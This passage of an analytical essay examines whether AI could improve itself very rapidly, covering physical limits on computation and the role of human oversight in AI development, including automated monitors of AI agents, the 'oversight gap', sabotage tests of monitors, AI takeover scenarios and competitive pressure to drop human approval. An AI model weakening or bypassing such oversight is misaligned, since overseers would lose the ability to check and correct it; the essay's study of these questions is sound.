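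### Waiting for the world

Suppose a company wants its AI to teach algebra so well that pupils still remember it a month later. The AI needs 13 seconds to think of a new way to explain equations and perhaps ten minutes of fine-tuning to adopt it. The lesson takes an hour. Then the AI has to wait a month to test whether the pupils remember the algebra, so it can complete only about twelve cycles a year, however fast it thinks. It could try a hundred explanations on different groups of pupils at the same time and keep the best, which would make each cycle more valuable but no shorter.

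This loop is open because it has to wait for the pupils. Medicine and business have the same problem. Directly testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that no AI can become much better at prediction just by changing itself. An AI that predicts the world starts with some assumptions and revises them in the light of data. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. But it can't know how to improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to get better data from outside. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that today's AI is near those limits. An AI might improve enormously by making better use of the data it already has.

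Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes a good case that an AI could get feedback from existing records instead of waiting for new experiments. He agrees that skill depends on feedback. Weather forecasters become very good because they soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out and may not improve with experience. But chess players get much of their feedback from old games, which they spend more time studying than they spend playing new ones. They guess the grandmaster's next move and then look it up. Similarly, an AI could predict what people wrote next in millions of recorded conversations and check its guesses without talking to anyone. It could also study many records in parallel.

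AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself as well as from records of games. After perhaps a year of training, it beat Lee Sedol, who had been playing professionally since 1995. Self-play works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which it can't do with people. A record of what a teacher said to a class also doesn't show how the class would have reacted to a different lesson. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments too.

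Companies are trying to turn some of these slow tests into quick ones. According to invertedpassion, a growing industry employs experts to build practice tasks for AI, such as a company takeover with realistic documents, spreadsheets and a list of what counts as success. A computer can then mark the AI's work in minutes, so nobody has to wait years to see whether the takeover makes money. But the AI learns to satisfy the expert's list, which is only as good as the expert's understanding of takeovers.

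When an experiment is unavoidable, a cleverer scientist may find a faster way to do it. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) imagine an AI studying how chips are made. People might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but the AI might get the same information from tiny experiments that finish much sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel also point out that laboratories complain about the shortage of good scientists, not about the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time as it faced a shortage of talent.

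Experiments could probably go faster than they do now. But a company that can buy both scientists and equipment will usually feel short of both. This is less of a coincidence than it seems, because the company will keep buying each until an extra dollar does about as much good on one as on the other. OpenAI's spending on salaries and research computing in 2024 fits this pattern. If there were a thousand times more scientists and each needed their own laboratory, most of them would be waiting for equipment.

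Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as developers put more AI agents on a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

An AI could avoid the slowest tests by concentrating on skills that don't need them. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and AI research but much more slowly at work that is hard to check. It could get better at AI research without first getting better at medicine or management. Sotala thinks an AI could become powerful through easily learned subjects such as software security. He concluded that a takeover within days or weeks was plausible, but ruled out an AI becoming superhumanly capable "literally instantly".

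## What physics allows

No machine in 2026 comes close to improving itself in a microsecond. Either nobody has built the right machine yet, or no such machine is possible. Physicists have worked out limits on how fast any computer could run. Some of these limits are very loose, but the speed of light is more restrictive.

Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) notes that signals in optical fibre move at about 70% of that speed, so they cover only about 200 metres. A computer can therefore get a reply within a microsecond only from machines less than about 100 metres away. Network equipment adds further delay. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) put the time for a single message on a fast data-centre network at about one microsecond.

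A cycle of self-improvement would need far more than one exchange between the machine's parts, so a machine that completed the cycle in a microsecond would have to be small. If the cycle had a thousand steps, and each needed an answer from the far side of the machine, the machine could be at most 15 centimetres across. With a million steps, the limit would be 0.15 millimetres. Larger machines can do a lot of work in a microsecond, but their distant parts can't exchange results that often.

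Physics leaves room for much smaller hardware, though. Sandberg suggests that molecular systems could store perhaps one bit per atom. At that density, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit into a cube about five thousandths of a millimetre wide, which light could cross 60 million times in a microsecond. Nobody knows how to build such a device, and the estimate includes no space for the parts that calculate.

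### The quantum speed limit

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move some physical system into a clearly different state, and the less energy the system has, the longer that takes. The minimum time is

Δt = πħ / 2E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Turned round, the formula says that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for 6 × 10^33.

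In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (2000) applied this to a one-kilogram laptop that used all the energy in its mass, E = mc². It could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd didn't suggest that anyone could build it. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, and even with one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with a bit on every atomic nucleus, he estimated 10^40 operations a second.

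Some real systems reach the quantum limit for the tiny amounts of energy they use. Lloyd cites small quantum computers, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) adds the first steps of photosynthesis.

Energy may limit computing speed less strictly than Lloyd's figure implies. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose speed, relative to its energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. This is possible because the computer passes through only a few fully distinct states, however many steps it performs. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel.

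### A month of training in a microsecond

Suppose an AI has to train a successor in each cycle, and the training takes 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A cluster of 100,000 such chips, doing useful work 40% of the time, would perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish the run in 29 days.

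To finish in a microsecond, the AI would need 10^32 operations a second, or 2.5 trillion such clusters. That rate is far beyond today's chips but also far below Lloyd's limits, so the number of operations is an engineering obstacle, not a physical one. Even if each arithmetic operation took ten thousand elementary ones, a tenth of a gram of ordinary matter could in principle perform them fast enough.

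The order of the operations is a much bigger problem. A model in training has to process a batch of text and adjust its weights before it can start the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation has to pass forward through all the layers and then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batches of four million tokens and a model with 100 blocks of layers, each needing two large multiplications in each direction. With these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations involves about 18 trillion tokens in 4.6 million batches, and 1.8 billion multiplications have to happen one after another. Their formula allows nine microseconds for each multiplication, mostly for starting the calculation and combining results from different chips. This gives a minimum of about 4.6 hours, with any number of chips.

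In a one-microsecond run, each of those multiplications would have about half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Light travels 160 nanometres in that time, about a five-hundredth of the width of a hair. Sandberg estimates that a molecular switch needs at least about one femtosecond to operate, because switching faster takes enough energy to break the molecule apart. Even one switching operation would therefore take too long, and each multiplication needs many. For example, a multiplication that adds up 12,000 products would need 14 rounds of addition, even with an unlimited number of processors adding them in pairs.

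So a computer made of molecules couldn't train a model of this size in a microsecond with today's training methods. Lloyd's more exotic machines might be able to. He calculates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds and could perform up to 10^32 operations in that time, largely one after another. But physicists don't know whether anyone could program a black hole, even in principle.

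A more practical option is to change the training method. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they help little, because the extra examples hardly change the direction of the adjustment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think more sophisticated methods of adjusting the weights might raise that size greatly, if anyone can make them practical for large models. Wider models with fewer layers would also help. To give each multiplication even a hundred femtoseconds, developers would have to cut the number of steps about 180-fold.

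### Getting rid of the heat

A computer that erases information has to give off heat. When a chip multiplies two numbers and keeps only the answer, for example, the original numbers are gone. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that each lost bit releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits: eight because two numbers go in and one comes out, and a little more for the steps in between. A perfect machine would then perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

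The next table applies this to the same training run and compares it with two less perfect kinds of hardware. World energy use averages about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power while running | Heat from one run, compared with exploding TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10^13 | 10 million terawatts | 2,400 tonnes |
| The best silicon chips possible | 4.7 × 10^15 | 21,000 terawatts | 5 tonnes |
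| Landauer limit, ten bits per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 3.3 terawatts | 0.8 kilograms |

The middle row uses Ho and colleagues' estimate for current types of chip, which they think could become about two hundred times more efficient than in 2023. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes very rough 4-bit arithmetic. More precise arithmetic would also raise the figure in the last row. For 32-bit numbers, *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts the Landauer limit at about 10^−19 joules per operation, which would raise that figure to ten terawatts.

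At the Landauer limit, continuous microsecond cycles would use about a sixth of the world's energy, but a single cycle would use less than a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents. Removing the heat would be difficult, because water pumped at ten metres a second moves only a hundredth of a millimetre in a microsecond. The machine would have to absorb nearly all the heat itself, which would warm a tonne of silicon by about five degrees per cycle. After 20 cycles it would be nearly 100 degrees hotter and would probably have to stop and cool down. Those 20 cycles might still be enough for a hard takeoff if each one doubled the AI's ability.

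But a tonne of silicon is a block about 75 centimetres wide, and light can cross it only 400 times in a microsecond. The machine would have to be large to handle the heat, but microscopic to complete 1.8 billion steps in that time.

A real machine would also get hotter than this, because the Landauer limit can be approached only by erasing bits very slowly. According to *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020), earlier studies suggest that erasing a bit in time τ takes at least kT ln 2 + C/τ of energy, where C depends on the method. Erasing the bit a thousand times faster makes the second term a thousand times larger.

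Only erasing information necessarily uses energy, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle get around the limit and run on almost no energy. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a "reversible" computer could do any computation. But it would have to keep all its intermediate results, and errors would build up unless it erased them. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* summarizes the argument that reversible computers would have to be much larger or slower than ordinary ones, so they would not help an AI improve itself in microseconds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that physicists in his field see the idea as "a non-starter".

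### If training needed far less computing

The figure of 10^26 operations applies only to training with current methods. A human lifetime of learning takes only about 10^24. Davidson and colleagues assumed in 2025 that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, and guessed that better methods could eventually cut that by a factor of between 10^9 and 10^17, which would leave between 10^12 and 10^20 operations. They admit that these guesses are very rough, but the guesses make it hard to treat today's requirement as a minimum.

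The table repeats the calculation for two runs that use less compute. The last two columns are again based on batches of four million tokens and 100 blocks of layers.

| Operations in the run | Time on one cluster at 4 × 10^19 a second | Clusters needed to finish in a microsecond | Shortest run with today's delays | Time per multiplication in a microsecond run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 2.5 trillion | 4.6 hours | 0.55 femtoseconds |
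| 10^22 | 4 minutes | 250 million | 2.7 minutes | 55 femtoseconds |
| 10^18 | 0.025 seconds | 25,000 | 1.6 seconds | 5,500 femtoseconds |

The smallest of these runs looks much less absurd. With the best possible silicon, it would need about 210 megawatts while running, as much as a large data centre already uses. The fastest semiconductor switches take about a picosecond, or 1,000 femtoseconds, so only five could work in sequence in the time available for each multiplication. A multiplication needs more than five, but a run lasting some tens of microseconds might be possible, and molecular switches might shorten it to one microsecond.

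For now, developers can do very little AI training with 10^18 operations, which is about a fiftieth of what Karpathy's nanochat uses to train its small chat model. For a microsecond takeoff to matter, they would have to find a way to train a very capable AI with a millionth of the computing in a human lifetime's learning. No law of physics rules this out, but nobody knows how to do it.

The AI would also have to come up with the improvement in the same microsecond. If it needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and each token passed through 100 layers, with two exchanges of results per layer, that would add another two million steps in a row. Each step could last at most half a picosecond, so all the hardware doing this reasoning would have to fit in a space less than a tenth of a millimetre across.

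The table matters more for slower takeoffs. If training a successor took only 10^18 operations, an AI could do it in a couple of seconds at today's network speeds. People would have time to notice a single cycle, but perhaps not to decide how to respond.

### Are brains already near the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of efficiency. He is disputing Yudkowsky's claim that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. If Cannell is right, an AI that matched the brain would already have made most of the possible gains, leaving little room for a hard takeoff.

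Cannell's argument starts from the brain's energy use. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on ten watts. Making it a million times more efficient would leave roughly one electronvolt of energy per operation. Cannell thinks that is too little, because a synapse does something like a multiplication, reliable bits take far more energy than the Landauer minimum, and sending signals along wires takes more still. He also thinks the brain's software is good, since evolution tried out an enormous number of designs and researchers have ended up with neural networks too.

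The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of the energy argument. A reliable bit does need more energy to store, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell put an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts because he assumed it had to work with varying signal strengths, as in the brain. The same multiplication done digitally could take less than a third of one electronvolt. Moving information need not take any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using power. On this view, Cannell's limits come from engineering, and a clever AI might get past them.

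Cannell answered that he had meant the limits for "conventional computation", and agreed that he should say so more often. Reversible computers might do better one day, but the takeoff he was arguing against was supposed to happen soon, on ordinary chips. This defence is reasonable, and it makes his claim much narrower. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

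Cannell's argument about energy, even if correct, has little bearing on speed. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts has as much power as ten million brains, and an AI running there can use that power to think faster rather than more efficiently. His critics add that an AI could get more chips. Cannell correctly replies that making chips takes time, but this is a limit on manufacturing.

His argument about retraining is stronger. He says each cycle of self-improvement requires a new training run, which he puts at 10^24 to 10^26 operations for an AI at human level. In 2023 he estimated that all the world's top AI chips, fewer than a million of them, could together perform 4 × 10^24 operations an hour. An AI that took over every one of them would need at least 15 minutes, or 900 million microseconds, for its first cycle. Each further level would take about ten times as much computing. There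 are many more chips now, but not nearly enough to bring 15 minutes close to a microsecond.

### The slow world outside

A faster processor doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Sandberg points out that to a very fast sensor the world is "dim and noisy", because so little light or sound arrives during each measurement. Suppose one point on a camera's sensor collects 10,000 particles of light in a hundredth of a second, enough for a decent picture. In a microsecond it collects one on average, and often none. A brighter lamp or a larger sensor would help, but a faster processor would not.

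Moving things is slower still. Sandberg gives the time between a command and the response as roughly

t = (2/v + K)L

where L is the size of the device being moved, v is the speed of the signal and K measures how sluggish the device is. For a metre-long steel arm, the signal itself takes only about a hundredth of a microsecond to go there and back. But a push travels through steel at about five kilometres a second, so the far end of the arm doesn't even begin to move until 200 microseconds after something pushes the near end. The delay shrinks with the size of the device. A steel lever a thousandth of a millimetre long could respond in less than a nanosecond, so microscopic machinery might keep up with a microsecond loop. Anything large enough to see would struggle.

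Car airbags show what happens when a fast computer has to wait for a physical event. The control unit has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. According to Sandberg, electronics could already do that in the early 1970s. Processors have become much faster since, and engineers have mostly used the extra speed to make better decisions in the same time.

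## Where people stand in AI development and what would remove them

A leading AI model takes months to build, and people still make the main decisions along the way. Removing them would mean handing those decisions over to AI. Engineers automated airbags because no driver could react in time, but AI companies don't yet have that reason to leave people out.

### One round of development

A round of development begins with people at the company deciding what the next model should be better at, such as programming or long research tasks, and which ideas to try first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research that follows into four activities: coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can already take part in all four. The paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research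 ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

People also decide how much computing power each team gets. Because all experiments draw on the same limited supply of chips, these decisions largely determine which ideas the teams can test.

Starting the big training run is the most expensive single decision. The journalist Kelsey Piper writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that pretraining a new leading model plausibly costs a billion dollars. During the run, engineers watch for signs of failure and step in when something looks wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, these engineers rely heavily on rules of thumb and improvised fixes.

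After further training, people read the results of evaluations, which test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. They then decide separately whether to release it within the company and whether to release it to the public. The internal release matters more for self-improvement because the new model can then start working on its successor. According to Piper, the pace of development picks up each time a company lets its own staff and systems use a new model.

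Chan and colleagues count decisions about research priorities, large training runs, the division of computing power and deployment as high-stakes. They suggest asking the people involved in each decision what AI contributed. Their answers could show whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without much change, which a signature on a form can't show.

### How much of the work AI does

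Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. OpenAI has also reported, according to Piper, that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's part in research and development as a whole. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of it in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while people supervise.

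IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the AI's part from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none reached AL5.

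Claude rates its own contribution, which makes the index less reliable, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. An AI could lead every task in a project that still spends most of its time waiting for meetings. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings, unless the way Claude rates its contribution changed a great deal.

Automatic systems do most of the supervision of AI agents at Anthropic. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions. If a person spent ten seconds approving each one, the job would take about 17,000 people working full time. An automatic monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of finished work. It flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person.

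People in AI development are already out of the loop for individual actions, except for a tiny fraction that reach them as a last resort. They are still involved in larger decisions.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI development has been automated and whether oversight is keeping up. One is a list of the actions AI systems are allowed to take, with the level of human approval each requires. Another tracks how researchers divide their time between doing the work and checking what AI has done. Companies could also compare how many defects turn up in AI-written work under different levels of human review, or tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a test environment and see how often the monitors catch it.

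Chan and colleagues aim to estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. It can also narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them more closely than human employees would accept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't set a level at which automation becomes excessive. A company could therefore publish all 14 numbers and still have no rule for when to stop.

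### Writing code and choosing what to write

An AI that writes 90% of the code may still make few decisions about what the code is for. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's programming agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most planning decisions and Claude made most decisions about how to carry them out. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

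People's share of the work in AI development has shrunk more than their influence over it. Someone who types one sentence and gets back a thousand lines of code has still decided what that code should do.

It is hard to infer from the amount of code how much this speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which investigated Anthropic's progress, estimated the effect on research output using several standard economic models. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

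The assumption about quality matters most. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Later figures give this some support. According to the October filing, each Anthropic engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day by the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks the company's research sped up that much.

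Staff estimates are lower than the code figures but still high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by the news site gentic.news, the median estimate was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the size of the staff survey and the framing of its questions, citing its own research showing how badly people judge such gains.

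AI is also starting to make some research decisions. gentic.news reports a test in which models picked the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a gain in judgement, but picking the next step in a project is much easier than deciding which project to start. According to the same report, Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

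### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence of the overall effect. It found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

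For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the company's rate of progress before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The first explanation would support the lower estimate and the second the higher one, and METR doesn't choose between them. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, so they are weaker evidence about messy work such as choosing a research direction.

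*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration behind the current pace, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, the guess means that AI alone increased the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also reports that much of the removed material allowed several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The material may still well make the case stronger, as METR's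 readers have tended to assume.

The exact figure matters partly because Anthropic has tied a safety rule to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks it already has.

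Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly on how much AI was speeding up research. In August it told the public that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

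A threshold that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is unreliable when the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The doubling is still important, but it is far from self-improvement in microseconds. Even if it had come entirely from shorter cycles, it would be one of the 43 halvings needed to cut a 100-day training run to a microsecond.

### Two readings of the same facts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. Before the update, even the most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at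 practically everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Others reach similar dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index. If that trend continues, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

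These forecasts are less independent than they look, because each relies heavily on evidence from inside a single company. Todd's date also depends on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share rose by another 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. Even 100% would not by itself remove people from AI development, because "leads" still includes human supervision.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a calmer view of the same developments. In the Associated Press explainer *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he points out that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Experiments in which AI improves other AI, such as Karpathy's, have brought small gains and no major creative leaps. On this reading, the developments of 2026 continue an existing pattern. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who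 runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, counters in the same article that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. He says the whole project is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Thickstun is right that the loop is old, but it can still speed up. METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The sceptics have a stronger case about what comes next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

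*When AI Builds AI*, released in January by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast automated research well, and that it may be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### The price of an hour's approval

Suppose a cycle of self-improvement takes nine hours of machine work and one hour for a person to read the results and approve the next step. At first there is little reason to remove the person, because doing so would make the cycle only 11% faster. But by Amdahl's law, keeping that hour limits any speed-up to a factor of ten, however fast the machines become. The hour becomes a significant delay well before that limit is reached. Once the machine work is nine times faster, human review takes up half the cycle.

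| Speed of the machine work | Cycle with approval | Share of the cycle spent on approval | Cycle without approval | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 10% | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% | 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 65 minutes | 92% | 5.4 minutes | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 60.5 minutes | 99% | 32 seconds | 112 times |
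| Infinitely fast | 1 hour | 100% | No time at all | Unlimited |

The person takes an hour to give approval in every row. That seems a sensible precaution in the first row, but by the fourth the machine work is so fast that her hour seems to be the whole delay. Removing her would make the loop 1 + h/m times as fast, where h is the approval time and m is the machine time, so the gain grows as the machines get faster. If the machine work took a microsecond, the loop would run about 3.6 billion times as fast without her.

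The figures in the table also hold only if somebody is always on duty. If the approvers all work the same eight hours each day and requests arrive at random times, a request waits an extra 5.3 hours on average for review.

Claude already writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's essay about AI that builds itself. The essay describes one possible future in which people still choose the direction, but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the upper figure, each employee would have about 29 seconds of an eight-hour day to oversee what one person used to do in a full day.

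A full round of model development today is still closer to the first row of the table. Suppose a round takes 100 days of machine work, and each of five decisions (aims, computing power, the training run, the evaluations and release) stops the work for a week. Removing people entirely would cut the round from 135 days to 100, a useful but modest gain for giving up every decision.

Leaving the machines idle would be expensive, though. If nearly all the cost of a billion-dollar run is for three months of machine time, a week's wait wastes about $78 million. A company would normally give the machines other work in the meantime, which reduces the waste but doesn't shorten the delay.

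A company could save time without dropping approval altogether. A person could approve ten cycles at once, or she could review each new version while the AI is already using it to build the next, which moves her from in the loop to on the loop. In the third row of the table, the AI would build eleven more versions during each hour-long review, so the company would need about a dozen reviewers to keep up. If a reviewer found a serious fault, she would have to decide what to do about all eleven later versions.

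### Why a company might drop it

Competition makes the hour spent on approval harder to keep. If two companies have the same ten-hour cycle, each cycle makes their AI 0.1% better, and one company drops approval, its AI will be 10% ahead after a year. The other company might accept that in order to be careful. But if the machines were ten times faster, while approval still took an hour and each cycle brought the same gain, the AI developed without approval would be about 170 times ahead.

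Money is at stake well before that. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. More revenue pays for more computing power, so a company that falls behind may find it harder and harder to catch up.

Anthropic's position shows how strong the pressure is. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. At the time, METR was inside the company measuring a doubling of its pace. This needn't be hypocrisy, since someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

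Competing companies still have a reason to keep some checks, because carelessness can waste a training run. If 2% of three-month runs have a flaw that a reviewer would catch, a one-day review saves an average of 1.8 days per run, more than the review takes. This reason weakens as cycles get shorter. With one-hour cycles, the same review saves an average of 72 seconds, so a company that counted only its own lost time would skip it and rerun the failures. But shorter cycles don't reduce the damage that a dangerous model could do to everyone else.

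Piper argues that reducing the human role is already company policy. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. As Piper describes the plan, people will end up reading experiment results and reports produced by AI and trying to check that the AI is still doing what it should, while new reports arrive before they have finished the old ones. She quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret."

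Piper concludes that there will necessarily be less and less human oversight. The plans do point that way, but "necessarily" is too strong. Chan and colleagues note that researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on checking, but might in practice spend it making AI more capable. Better monitoring tools could help with the checking. Given the incentives, a decline in oversight still seems more likely.

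Governments compete too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs entirely without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, making overall progress perhaps ten times faster. They argue that a country might see a rival's recursion as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it, and might sabotage it. Fear of sabotage could deter a country from starting a recursion, or persuade it to start early in the hope of finishing before anyone noticed.

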